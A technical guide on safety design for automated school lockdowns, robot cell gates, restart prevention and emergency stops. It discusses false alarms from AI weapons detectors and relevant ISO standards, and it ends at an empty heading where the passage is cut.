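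### From the alarm to the all-clear

An automated lockdown runs roughly like this:

1. A camera model or other detector raises an alarm.
2. A person may look at the images and confirm or cancel it.
3. The access system locks a set of doors, while messages go to staff and police.
4. Police search the building and open the locked rooms.
5. Someone ends the lockdown, and the doors return to their ordinary state.

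People can end up on the wrong side of a door at every step.

| Step | Shut in with the threat | Shut out of shelter | Cut off from rescuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The camera loses sight of the attacker, and the system locks the wrong part of the building | A false alarm locks rooms while pupils are between lessons | The alert gives police the wrong location |
| Check | The attacker enters a room before its door locks | Some teachers lock early by hand, with pupils still in the corridor | The reviewer hesitates before calling police |
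| Locking | A corridor door locks with pupils and attacker on the same side | A pupil comes back from the toilet to a locked classroom | The main entrance locks before police arrive |
| Search | Nobody outside knows that the attacker is in an occupied room | A teacher is afraid to open the door to a late arrival | Officers have no key, or their cards do not work |
| All-clear | A premature all-clear unlocks rooms for the attacker | Doors stay locked after the danger has passed | An injured person lies in a room that nobody has checked |

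An automated lockdown never starts if the detector misses the weapon. At Antioch High School in Nashville, a 17-year-old fired 10 shots within 17 seconds in January 2025, killing another student and then himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the school's Omnilert AI weapons detection system was running at the time. Omnilert told the magazine that the attacker had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. Staff therefore need a way to start a lockdown by hand, and each teacher needs a way to lock the classroom door from inside without waiting for a central command.

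### Which side of the door to lock

The lockdown command should lock a room's door only against entry, so people inside can still open it. A false lockdown then traps nobody in the room, and people who hear the attacker coming through a window can still run.

Corridor doors are harder to lock safely because people may need to flee through them in either direction, so neither side can be treated as "the outside". Locking a pair of doors halfway along a corridor might contain an attacker, but unless each part of the corridor has its own exit, the designer should let the doors close and leave them unlocked. Even with an exit on each side, locking the doors can keep pupils in the same part of the corridor as the attacker. A camera system used to determine which side the attacker is on would also have to locate everyone else correctly.

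That still leaves the pupil outside the locked classroom. If the door has a small window or viewer, a teacher can see who is outside and let the pupil in. Staff cards can keep working from outside during a lockdown, so any adult in the corridor can open the nearest room. An attacker might steal a card, but the system can disable that one card, and disabling them all would leave every adult in the corridor without shelter. Toilets and other rooms off the corridor should lock from the inside. Pupils on the playing field may be safest running away from the building, and the plan should say so instead of sending them back to an entrance that has just locked.

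### The false alarms in Maryland and Florida

On 20 October 2025, four boys were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos, as possibly holding a gun.

The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The students sued in November 2026. Simpson (2026) summarises their account in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They say eight officers came,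 several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four boys.

Nothing in the school system's account suggests that the alert started a lockdown or locked a door. No exit hardware would have prevented the harm, which came from armed officers responding to an alert that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes earlier.

The Florida case did involve a lockdown. On 9 December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a pupil at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. He was wearing a military costume for a dress-up day and holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The school declared a "Code Red". According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), an officer searched classrooms until dispatchers looked more closely at the image and told him the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding.

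How the Code Red started is less clear. The principal told families that the boy's behaviour "triggered the Code Red to activate", according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). The alert may have started the lockdown automatically, or someone may have declared it after reading the alert. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether any doors locked electronically or staff locked them by hand. Neither case is evidence of an AI system locking people in.

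Both companies defended their products. Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). On its blog, Omnilert later quoted Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the incident, as saying in a radio interview that the system "works 100% of the time." ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error, because it was better to send police than not to.

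These replies are reasonable if the detector only flags images for a person to check, since a boy in combat dress aiming a clarinet down a corridor is worth checking. But a system can work "as designed" and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, and false alarms matter far more when they can lock doors.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Real attacks are so rare that even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each school has one false alarm a month and that a real attack happens once in 1,000 school-years, a school-year being one school for one year. If f is the number of false alarms a year, a the number of attacks a year and d the share of attacks that the detector catches, the number of false alarms for each real one is

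f / (a × d) = 12 / (0.001 × 1) = 12,000.

That figure assumes that the detector catches every attack. If it catches half, there are 24,000 false alarms for each real one. Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a large technical improvement, but even a detector that caught every attack would still raise 1,200 for each real one. Schools can also make a detector less sensitive, but a safety consultant quoted in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) warns that they then risk missing weapons.

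A high confidence score does not solve this problem. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that Allen had a gun (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The meaning of such a score depends on how common guns were in the pictures used to calibrate it. If half of those pictures showed guns, a score of 90 per cent means that the image is nine times as likely to occur when there is a gun as when there is not. If only one in 10,000 of the objects that the camera examines in a school is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.09 per cent. A designer who sets the locks to close at "90 per cent" has therefore probably chosen a much lower threshold than it appears.

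Figures from actual systems support the same conclusion, although they measure slightly different things. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to police. At these rates, out of every 10,000 flagged objects, 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need police. Some of the other 99 per cent of alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far in treating them all as false positives.

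Entrance scanners can be worse. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports that Evolv scanners in neighbouring Baltimore City check 14,000 morning entries a day across 27 high schools and raise an alert on about 30 per cent of them. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, and the schools said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year. Staff can tolerate this rate because an alert leads only to a bag check. If the same alerts triggered door locks, the schools would lock down every morning. False alarms can lead a school to switch off its detector even when no locks are involved, as TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026) describes.

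### Confirming before or after the doors lock

A human check prevents most false lockdowns but delays real ones. Suppose the reviewer rejects 96 per cent of the false alarms in the example above. The delay might be 5 seconds, the upper end of the range in ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026), which gives "3 to 5 seconds" as the company's fastest time from detection to alert. Or it might be 2 minutes, about as long as Baltimore County's staff spent on the Kenwood images.

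| Over 1,000 school-years | Lock at once | Confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| False lockdowns | 12,000 | 480 |
| For one school | One a month | About one every two years |
| Delay in the one real attack | None from checking | 5 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Distance an attacker walks meanwhile, at 1.5 metres a second | None | 7.5 to 180 metres |
| Risk that a reviewer dismisses the real attack | None | Unknown |

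All ten shots at Antioch were fired within 17 seconds. A five-second check leaves some of that time to lock doors, but a two-minute check doesn't. ZeroEyes' figure is a vendor's best case, so a school should also ask the company how long the slowest tenth of its responses take.

The reviewer's judgement is also less independent than it looks. Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded the Kenwood image, and ZeroEyes says trained employees review alerts before sending them, so human review stopped neither false alarm. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that someone told by a computer that there is a gun, and who knows that seconds matter, will lean towards agreeing. Someone at the school can also know things that a reviewer in another state cannot, such as that it is dress-up day. A wider or later view from the cameras may help more than another look at the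 flagged frame. Long runs of false alarms make reviewers less alert, which is another reason not to treat the 96 per cent as fixed.

The choice is easier if the system responds in two stages. Locking classroom doors against entry, while still letting people leave freely, does little harm if the alarm is false. With one false alarm a month, each taking two minutes to check, a school's classrooms would be locked for 24 minutes a year. The system can therefore lock classrooms immediately, but wait for confirmation before it locks the building's entrances, announces an attack or summons armed officers. At Kenwood, the police response caused the harm, and it should have required a confirmed alert.

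A school can go further and keep classroom doors locked against entry during every lesson. The AI controller then doesn't have to lock classrooms, so its errors or a reviewer's delay can't affect those doors. Late pupils have to knock, which interrupts lessons. Teachers may wedge doors open to avoid the interruptions, so managers have to check for wedges.

### Who may cancel, and when the lockdown ends by itself

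At Kenwood, safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation text, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school system says principals receive these notifications only for awareness, but the principal acted on this one, which led to a police response.

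The remedy is to keep one live record of each alarm and have every message link to it, with "CANCELLED" across the picture if the alarm is called off. A screenshot taken before the cancellation won't show it, and the lawsuit alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer. Police dispatchers should therefore check the live record or call the safety office before sending officers to an alarm that began with a camera. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, since 15 had received this one. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends them only to its security team, according to a news story reposted by FOP Lodge 4. A short list reduces confusion, but the plan must still work when half the people on it are unavailable.

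Cancelling a false alert before any door locks is a small decision, so one trained person can make it. Ending a lockdown that has begun needs more care, because an attacker may force someone to do it or use a stolen login. Two people can share that decision, one of them outside the building. Waiting for the second person does limited harm if everyone can already leave. The AI controller should not be able to end a lockdown, even if its cameras no longer show a weapon, because the weapon may be in a bag or a camera may have failed.

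A time limit releases people if everyone forgets the lockdown or the server that should end it crashes. But if every lockdown expires after ten minutes, an attacker can wait in the corridor until the locks open. The limit should depend on who gave the command. A lock command from the AI alone might expire after five minutes unless a person confirms it, while a confirmed lockdown lasts until people end it. The people who could confirm it may be hiding or hurt, so a press of any panic button or a decision by off-site staff should also count as confirmation.

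When the command expires, each door should return to its scheduled state for that hour. Unlocking every door would be a poor default at night, when the entrance should be locked. The timer should run on the door panel so that it still works if the server crashes.

### Fire alarm or security alarm

During a lockdown, people must still be able to get out when a fire alarm sounds. An attacker who knows this may set off the alarm to open doors and bring people into the corridor. Giving the security alarm priority over the fire alarm would prevent this but could trap people in a burning building, and an attacker can start a real fire.

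Latches with inside levers remove most of the conflict between lockdown and escape, because people can always get out and the fire alarm doesn't have to unlock the outside. Magnetic locks release when the fire alarm goes off, so an attacker can open every room that relies on one by pulling an alarm handle. Designers should avoid magnetic locks on rooms meant to shelter people.

Stairwell doors remain a weak point because the fire alarm has to unlock them from the stair side, which may let an attacker on the stairs enter any floor. Designers should assume this will happen and rely on the locks of the rooms on each floor.

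People's response to a fire alarm is harder to control than the hardware. Years of fire drills have taught them to leave, so they may walk out of a locked room towards the attacker, or they may stay put in a real fire because they suspect a trick. Showing whether a smoke detector or a manual alarm handle started the alarm can help someone in charge decide what to announce, although gunfire may also set off smoke detectors. Some buildings could briefly delay the general evacuation signal when a manual alarm sounds during a confirmed lockdown, but only if the local fire authority agrees. The door lever has to work throughout, so that people who smell smoke can leave without waiting for the announcement.

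If an AI controller assesses which alarm is genuine, it can send the result to the people making the announcement, but the result should not change which locks release.

### Classroom barricade devices

Some schools add a barricade device to the classroom door, such as a bar across the frame, a bracket over the door closer or a pin into the floor. Supporters point out that a device costs less than a new lock, needs no power or network, and may hold against kicks that would break an ordinary latch. A teacher can also fit it from inside the room, whereas some older locks have to be locked with a key from the corridor, possibly in sight of the attacker. A floor pin also helps if an attacker breaks the glass beside the door and reaches through to the inside lever, which stays unlocked to allow free egress.

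Opponents worry that someone inside could use the device to seal a room with victims in it and keep police out. Pupils may also have to remove it in smoke if the teacher who knows how is injured or absent, and young children may not be strong enough. A loose device may be in a drawer or the next room when people need it.

The 2021 International Building Code supports the opponents' position on the main points. Under the code, classroom doors that lock against intruders must open freely from inside, and people must be able to unlock them from outside with a key or other approved means. Some jurisdictions have allowed barricades anyway, so an inspector has to check the local rule.

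The supporters' best argument is about the flaws of bad locks, and a good lock fixes most of them. The teacher can lock the door from inside without stepping into the corridor, a lever still opens it from inside, and police can open it from outside with a key. Stronger glass, or glass placed out of arm's reach of the lever, keeps an attacker from breaking a pane and reaching in to open the door. These locks and glass cost more than barricades and take longer to install. A school that uses barricades until then should choose a type that comes off in one movement and that police can release from outside, and should give police the release tool in advance.

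The access system that runs an automated lockdown usually cannot detect a barricade. After the all-clear, its screen may show a classroom as unlocked while the bar is still in place, so somebody has to visit each room.

### When the people outside cannot get in

Locks that keep attackers out can also stop rescuers. A network fault had this effect during Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, although the incident involved neither a lockdown nor, as far as the reports show, an AI controller. A change to the infrastructure coordinating traffic between Facebook's data centres took its services offline for more than five hours. Some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their badges had stopped working, and security engineers could not reach server areas, according to a New York Times report reprinted by San Jose Inside. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing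 them in buildings amid outage* repeated the claim but cited the same newspaper, so it is not independent confirmation. Facebook (2021) explained that it sent engineers to the data centres because its normal and backup network access had both failed, and that strong physical security slowed their entry.

These reports describe people locked out and include no account of anyone trapped inside, but the fault delayed those who came to fix it. A school or office can avoid a similar delay by giving police and firefighters a mechanical key, perhaps in a locked box at the entrance that only they can open. A box with an electronic lock on the building's network would fail along with the doors. The key must also open the inner rooms, and someone should test it in each lock whenever hardware is changed.

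A ransomware attack on the Seehotel Jägerwirt, an Austrian hotel, left it unable to make new key cards for a day, according to its managing director, Christoph Brandstätter. The case is often told as a story about guests trapped in their rooms, but he denied that anyone had been locked in, since hotel locks have to open from the inside even when the system fails. In a statement quoted by IFSEC Global, he also denied that guests had been locked out: "nobody was locked in or out". Fortune (2017) had reported that the attack kept guests from entering their rooms and that the hotel paid a ransom in Bitcoin. IBTimes UK traced the story of trapped guests to early English-language reports that guests could no longer get into their rooms.

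Brandstätter had a commercial reason to play down the attack, but his account fits the way these locks usually work. The lock on the room door reads the card, so cards already issued can keep working when the computer that makes new ones is down. Guests who arrive during the outage need another way in, such as a staff member with a mechanical master key.

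## Getting a person out of a machine enclosure

A robot can restart while someone is locked inside its fence. For example, a technician stops a robot, opens the gate and goes in to free a jammed casting. The casting has slid behind the conveyor, so she kneels to reach it, and nobody outside can see her. A colleague notices the open gate and idle robot, closes the gate, resets the controls and restarts production. In a more automated plant, a motor may close the gate and scheduling software may restart the robot as soon as the gate switch signals "closed".

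The gate switch was working properly, but it detects only the position of the gate, and someone can still be inside the fenced area, or cell, when the gate is closed. A hatch that admits only an arm rarely causes this problem, because anyone closing it would notice the person reaching through. ISO (2024) uses the term "whole body access" for enclosures that a person can fit completely inside.

### From stop request to open gate

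Guard locking holds a gate shut until the danger inside has ended. Suppose a cutting spindle takes 8 seconds to stop and is 2 seconds' walk from the gate. If opening the gate only triggers a stop, someone who walks in can reach the spindle 6 seconds before it stops turning. The 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the standard on gate interlocks, therefore allows a gate without guard locking only where people take longer to reach the hazard than the machine takes to stop.

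With guard locking, an entry goes like this:

1. The technician presses a request button at the gate.
2. The robot control brings the arm to a suitable stopping point, and the spindle begins to slow.
3. The safety controller waits for a sensor to confirm that everything has stopped, or for a timer to run out.
4. The safety controller withdraws the bolt.
5. The technician opens the gate, and the gate switch prevents the machine from starting while it is open.

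A timer is simple, but its delay is based on an old measurement. If someone set it to 10 seconds and worn brakes now take 12 to stop the spindle, the gate opens while the spindle is still turning. A standstill sensor keeps the gate locked until the spindle stops, however long that takes, but a faulty one can leave the gate locked after the machine has stopped. An AI controller may request entry on someone's behalf, but it should not supply the standstill signal.

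In a power cut, a fail-secure bolt stays locked, which keeps people away from a spindle that is still coasting but also locks in anyone already inside. A fail-safe bolt unlocks immediately, when the spindle may still be turning. ISO 14119 recognises both designs. It also distinguishes between locks that protect people and locks that only prevent interruptions to the process, so an inspector should ask which kind is on the gate.

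### Escape, emergency and auxiliary release

ISO 14119 describes three ways to open a locked gate when the normal sequence is unavailable or too slow. The current edition, from 2024, has a separate clause for each.

| Release | Where the person stands | What they need | When they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape release | Inside | Hands only | To leave the enclosure |
| Emergency release | Outside | Hands only | To rescue someone or fight a fire |
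| Auxiliary release | Outside | A tool or key | When the lock has failed |

Suppliers do not always distinguish emergency releases from auxiliary releases. Axelent, which makes machine fencing, describes the emergency release as "using a special tool to forcibly open the guard locking switch". This contradicts ISO's 2013 definition of an emergency release as one that a person operates by hand "without aids". ISO specified a tool or key only for the auxiliary release, which it described as unsuitable for emergencies or escape. DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Schlüsseltransfersystemen* (2026), a German guide revised to match the current edition of the standard, makes the same distinction for gates with key-operated locks and includes loss of power among the uses of the auxiliary release.

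A rescuer may not know where to find the special tool that some gate releases need. An inspector can check whether a gate needs one by trying to open it from outside without tools.

Standards for particular machines can set different rules. According to Axelent's *Locked in a cage together with a lion*, the standard for cranes in automated warehouses, EN 528, requires fence doors to open outwards, always open from inside without a key, and open from outside only with a key. The warehouse therefore has to keep that key where rescuers can get it at any hour.

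A gate may need an emergency release even if another gate is already open. Fortress Safety, a maker of gate locks, gives the example of an operator who collapses far from the open entrance of a large installation, so rescuers have to go in through a different gate. A person trying to escape may also need a different gate if the robot is between them and the one they came in through, so the designer should consider an escape release on every gate a person might run to.

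Designers working to the European version should cite EN ISO 14119:2025 with its June 2026 amendment. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO's 2024 text unchanged.

### What an escape release has to do

Rob Lewis is managing director of Fortress Interlocks, which sells safety keys as an alternative to escape releases. Lewis, in *An in-depth look at the EN ISO 14119 standard*, lists four requirements from the 2013 edition:

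- People inside can unlock the gate easily, without aids, in any operating condition.
- They operate the release by hand, and it acts directly on the locking mechanism.
- Using it commands the machine to stop.
- Nobody can reach it from outside.

"Any operating condition" includes a power cut, a frozen planner and a robot in mid-cycle. The second requirement rules out a button that only signals software to withdraw the bolt. On a bolted gate, the handle or push bar has to move the bolt directly, the way the inside lever on an office door withdraws the latch.

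The stop command protects anyone else in the cell and whoever comes in through the opened gate. Putting the release only on the inside prevents staff from using it as a quick way in. Someone outside a mesh fence may be able to reach through and push the bar, so the designer may need to fit a solid panel around it.

The risk assessment determines whether a gate needs an escape release. Lewis suggests asking whether a person can walk in, whether the area is too large to see across, and whether it has blind spots. Dold, another maker of safety keys, says the release handle cannot be mounted inside some tanks, mixers, press chambers and cramped machine rooms. People who enter these spaces depend entirely on measures that prevent a restart.

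### Reaching the gate takes time

The main objection to escape releases is that they do nothing until the person reaches the gate. Lewis makes this argument to sell keys, but the spindle example supports it.

Suppose the machine restarts while the technician is beside the spindle. If she reacts instantly and the way is clear, she reaches the gate in 2 seconds and pushes the bar. By then the spindle has been speeding up for 2 seconds and may need the full 8 seconds to stop, so it can be dangerous for 10 seconds in all. The robot arm may also cross her path before she reaches the gate. If she was lying under the conveyor, she would need much longer than 2 seconds to get there.

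If the person inside could press an emergency stop button beside the spindle within half a second, the dangerous period would fall from 10 seconds to at most 8.5. The run-down would still take up nearly all of that time, so better brakes would help more than a closer gate.

Fortress Safety also warns that all three releases give access to the machine even if it is still running down. A colleague who sees the technician come out and runs in to help someone else can reach the spindle 6 seconds before it stops. The designer can't delay the escape release to prevent this, because people may need it to get away from a fire or a moving robot. A lamp at the gate that stays lit until the standstill sensor confirms a stop would at least warn the colleague.

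An escape release is still worth having because it lets people out if the machine has not restarted, or if they are far enough from the danger to reach the gate. But a cell that people can walk into also needs a way to prevent a restart while someone is inside.

### Keeping the machine from restarting

According to ISO, closing and locking a gate with guard locking must not by itself start the machine. The 2013 edition also describes a "control guard", which does start the machine when closed, but this makes sense only where nobody can remain inside.

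Requiring a separate start command is not enough, because the colleague in the opening example gave one. Pilz's *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025) explains that the 2024 edition requires devices such as a manual reset or presence detection for walk-in gates with a risk of unexpected start-up, as well as suitable escape and emergency releases. Pilz sells such devices, but also helped develop the edition. A 2025 draft of another standard, ISO 12895, deals specifically with people who might remain inside undetected. ISO lists energy isolation, presence sensing, manual reset and start-up warnings among the draft's measures.

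Each of the main measures can miss someone:

| Measure | What keeps the machine stopped | Who it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Personal key | The key is out of its lock | Someone who followed a colleague in without taking a key |
| Presence sensing | A sensor detects a person | Someone outside its field, such as on top of the conveyor |
| Reset button in view of the cell | Nobody has pressed the button | Someone hidden behind equipment |
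| Lockout | A padlock holds the energy supply off | Someone who skipped the padlock for a quick job |

**Personal keys** belong to the family of trapped-key systems, which dates from the 1920s. In these systems, a key physically links two locks so that people can operate them only in a fixed order. For example, a technician turns off the machine at a key switch, which frees the key to open the gate. The gate lock then traps the key until someone closes the gate again, so nobody can turn the machine back on while the gate is open.

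DGUV points out that a machine with a short run-down can stop in the time it takes to carry the key to the gate. In the spindle example, if the switch is 3 seconds from the gate, the spindle will still be turning when the person arrives, because it takes 8 seconds to stop. The system therefore also needs a device that withholds the key until the spindle has stopped.

The technician takes a personal key, which the standard calls a "personnel key", into the cell. The gate does not open until she removes the key, and the machine cannot restart until she puts it back. A key exchange unit can release several keys at once, so that each person takes one and production cannot resume until all the keys are back. If the system supports it, a key can also enable a special mode such as teaching, in which a technician programs the robot's movements from inside the fence.

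Lewis claims that people who use safety keys are "100% protected from an unexpected start-up". This would be true only if everyone took a key and the key controlled every machine that could hurt them. Suppose two people enter a cell together 100 times a year, and the second forgets to take a key on one entry in 50. Twice a year, on average, someone is inside without a key, and the machine can restart if the first person leaves and returns theirs while the second is still there. Someone could also restart the machine with a spare key from a supervisor's drawer. ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the readily available objects that people use to bypass interlocks.

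Fortress Safety, from the same business as Lewis, is more careful and acknowledges that personal keys do not replace every supplementary release. Someone carrying a key may still need to leave through another gate or have a rescuer come in through one.

Even so, Lewis is right that the lock has two advantages over a padlock. The key is already at the gate, and the gate will not open until someone removes the key, so the person entering can't forget to take it. His article gives no accident figures, but this advantage follows from how the lock works.

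**Presence sensing** works without any action by the person inside, so it can protect a visitor who doesn't know about the key system. However, a scanner near the floor may miss someone who has climbed onto the conveyor, and a large machine may hide someone behind it. Designers can add scanners or reshape the cell so that nobody can stand in the blind spots. A model that analyzes camera images may trigger an additional stop or block a restart, but it should never permit a restart.

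**A reset button** makes a person confirm that the cell is empty. It belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach it. ISO 13855:2024 covers where to place such controls relative to people in the guarded space. If the cell has a blind corner, the designer can require the technician to press a button in that corner, then leave, close the gate and press a second button outside within, say, 15 seconds. This makes her look into the corner, though someone else could still enter between the presses.

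**Lockout** cuts off the machine's energy supply. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the isolator, and then the team releases or secures any stored energy. It is the right choice for work on the mechanism itself, because a key or scanner that prevents the motors from starting may not stop a raised arm from falling. Its weakness, Dold observes, is that people have to choose to use it. If clearing a jam takes 30 seconds and locking out takes 5 minutes, ten jams in a shift require 50 minutes of lockout. A manager who requires lockout without reducing the number of jams should expect people to skip it.

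A start-up warning can supplement these measures, but the person inside still has to get out or stop the machine herself. If a technician is 2 seconds from the gate, a 2-second siren gives her no time to recognise the sound or stand up. The warning should last long enough for the slowest person in the worst position to reach a stop button or the gate, and pressing the button or opening the gate should cancel the start.

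A well-placed reset button and an escape release may be enough for a small cell with a clear view from the gate. The case for combining personal keys with presence sensing is stronger in a large cell with blind spots, because the scanner may still detect a person who forgets to take a key.

### A robot from the next cell

All these measures can fail if the designer puts the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose two robots in neighbouring cells share a fixture, a frame that holds parts in position. The technician enters the second cell through its gate, which stops the second robot. The first robot keeps working because it is behind a different gate. When the fixture is ready for another part, the first robot reaches across to load it and strikes her.

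The best protection for a worker behind the second gate is a fixed barrier that the first robot can't reach past, but this may be impossible if both robots have to reach the fixture. If so, the second gate has to stop every machine that can enter the space behind it, and the personal key and lockout procedure must cover the same machines. A key that stops only the second robot would give the worker false confidence, and locking out only that robot would leave the first one running. An escape release at the second gate would probably be too late. A scanner around the fixture can stop the first robot if someone enters by another route.

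A designer can find such gaps by drawing each robot's reach on the floor plan and listing every gate a person could use to enter that area. If the robot uses a learned planner, the drawing has to show everywhere the arm and any part it carries can physically reach.

### When an AI scheduler restarts the cell

An AI scheduler assigns parts to robot cells and sets when each cell makes them. It may restart a robot after a parts shortage, a software update or a change of order, often with nobody nearby. A person who walks over to restart a cell may notice a toolbox by the gate or hear someone inside, but a scheduler usually has only the signals that someone has connected to it.

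It also restarts cells more often. If, for illustration, a plant's schedulers restart cells after 200 gate openings a day, and one opening in 100,000 leaves someone inside unnoticed, the plant can expect to restart a cell with a person inside about once every 500 days. A mistake that seems negligible at one gate may therefore matter across a whole plant.

Permission to restart has to come from outside the scheduler. The safety controller can hold that permission and withdraw it whenever a gate opens, a key leaves its lock, a scanner detects someone or anyone uses a release. Only a person at the cell can restore it, after the keys are back and the area is clear. The scheduler can queue a job and send a start request, but the motors have no power until permission is restored.

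Someone has to approve a restart only if a person could have entered the enclosure since the last check. If the robot paused because it ran out of castings, and the gate stayed locked with nobody inside, the earlier check still holds and the scheduler can resume work. The safety controller should determine which case applies from its own record of the gates, keys and sensors, since the scheduler may have missed a gate opening while its connection was down.

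The scheduler must also be unable to trigger the reset. If a software agent can operate a touchscreen, it can press a reset button there. A physical button wired to the safety controller prevents this, provided that no network message can imitate its signal. The scheduler may command the powered gate to close, but the gate should stop if it meets an obstruction, and its escape release must work as soon as the bolt engages.

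If the scheduler sends a message saying "Cell 4 is clear, please reset", the person who receives it may press even a physical reset button without checking the cell. The message should say only that the cell is waiting to be reset, and leave the check to the person at the fence. Managers should also avoid ranking staff by how quickly they respond, because this rewards skipping the check.

If the technician uses the escape release, the scheduler should treat the cell as unavailable. Otherwise, it may send the neighbouring robot to the shared fixture to keep production going. The safety controller has to block that movement too, because someone may still be inside.

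## Stopping a robot

A robot takes time to stop after someone presses the emergency stop, and it remains dangerous until it has stopped. For example, the fenced arm may be moving at 2 metres a second when someone presses the button.

1. The push forces the button's contacts apart and interrupts a current.
2. The safety controller detects the interruption and signals the drive, the electronics that feed the motors.
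3. The drive either slows the motors under power or removes their torque immediately.
4. Spring-closed brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm.

The AI controller has no part in this sequence. It receives a status signal so that it can discard its plan.

If the first two steps take 30 milliseconds, the arm moves 6 centimetres before anything slows it. Motors braking at 5 metres per second squared need another 40 centimetres to stop it, for a total of 46 centimetres. Removing torque immediately can lengthen the stop. If the brakes need 100 milliseconds to close, the arm coasts another 20 centimetres before they slow it, and with equally strong brakes it stops after 66 centimetres.

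### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brakes the machine under power and then cuts it. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. Leuze's *E-Stop* explains that ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 allow category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2.

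| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at speed | Coasts until the brakes close, and may leave its planned path | Slows under control, then loses power | Slows under control, but a drive fault could move it again |
| Arm holding a load | May sag before the brakes grip; a gripper that needs power lets go | Brakes close before the motors lose power; the gripper needs its own way to hold on | Motors and gripper hold the load while the power lasts |
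| Mobile robot | May coast, or tip if its brakes lock the wheels | Slows at a rate that keeps it upright, then brakes | Stands ready to move, for example while someone walks past |

The safest choice for the loaded arm is usually a category 1 stop, with a gripper that holds on by a spring or a separate supply. Leuze, a sensor maker, distinguishes an emergency stop from an "emergency off", which cuts off a supply of energy but doesn't necessarily stop the machine. For example, a vertical axis without a brake can still drop after someone shuts off its compressed air. An inspector should therefore check which of the two a red button triggers.

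A category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake the arm. If a faulty drive keeps the arm moving at 2 metres a second and a timer cuts the power after half a second, the arm travels a metre before its brakes begin to close. A safety controller that measures deceleration can cut the power as soon as it detects that the arm isn't slowing.

### What the button has to do

The main requirements for an emergency stop are easy to check at the machine, and most need no special equipment.

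| Requirement | Reason | What an inspector can try |
|---|---|---|
| Red actuator on a yellow background | People recognise it without reading | Look for it from where an operator stands |
| Contacts that the push forces apart | A spring alone may not separate contacts that have stuck | Check the type on the data sheet |
| Latching | The stop outlasts the press | Press, let go, and send a start command |
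| Manual reset that does not restart motion | Someone may still be near the robot | Release the button with a job waiting in the planner |
| Priority over all other functions | The AI may still be sending commands | Press it in every operating mode while the planner is running |

Leuze puts the actuator between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform where people stand. A collar around the button can prevent accidental presses but must not make the button harder to press deliberately. ISO requires the instructions to include inspecting the machine before resetting the stop. A stop icon on a touchscreen does not meet these requirements, nor does a shouted "stop" that a language model has to interpret.

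ISO 13850 sets no maximum distance between emergency stop buttons, but some standards for particular machines do. For packaging machines, Leuze cites a rule that nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to reach one, which allows buttons 10 metres apart. A draft standard for conveyors allowed 40 metres on straight lines longer than 80 metres. A cord along the line can replace a row of buttons, because people can pull it at any point.

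### Several robots in one space

A button's span of control is the machinery it stops. By default, ISO requires every button to stop the whole machine, but it allows smaller spans where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. Spans may overlap, but people at a button must be able to tell which machinery it stops and connect that with the hazard in front of them.

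A button beside the fixture that the two robots share should stop both, because someone pressing it may not know which arm is about to move. Buttons at the far ends of the cells could stop one robot each, but having every button stop both is easier to understand and usually loses little production. Leuze complains that ISO 13850 does not clearly define how to mark a button that stops only some of the machines. One solution is to put a floor plan beside the button with the stopped area coloured in.

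The controls of robots from different manufacturers have to share the emergency stop signal. In the arrangement Leuze describes, each machine reports its emergency stops to a central safety control, which sends a stop to every machine in the affected span. Each machine needs either an extra safety output and input or a safety-rated data link.

Mobile robots move between the areas covered by different stop buttons. If the AI scheduler keeps the list of robots in an area, a robot missing from the list will keep moving after someone presses the button. The simplest remedy is for each fixed button to stop every mobile robot on the floor. Stopping 30 robots because of one is expensive, so a large warehouse may prefer smaller areas, but then the safety system needs its own way to detect which robots are in each.

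### Why the button does not replace a guard

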